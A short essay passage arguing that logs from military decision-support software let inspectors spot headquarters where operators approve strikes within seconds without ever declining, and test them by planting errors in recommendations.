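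Decision support systems make one part of enforcement easier. Nobody can measure how frightened a soldier in a trench was, but the software can record when an operator opened a file, which images she looked at and how many seconds passed before she approved the strike. A military inspector with those records could find a headquarters where operators typically approved a strike in 20 seconds and had not declined one for a month. She could not tell from the records alone whether the targets were all good or the operators had stopped questioning the recommendations, but she would know to plant the next three errors at that headquarters.
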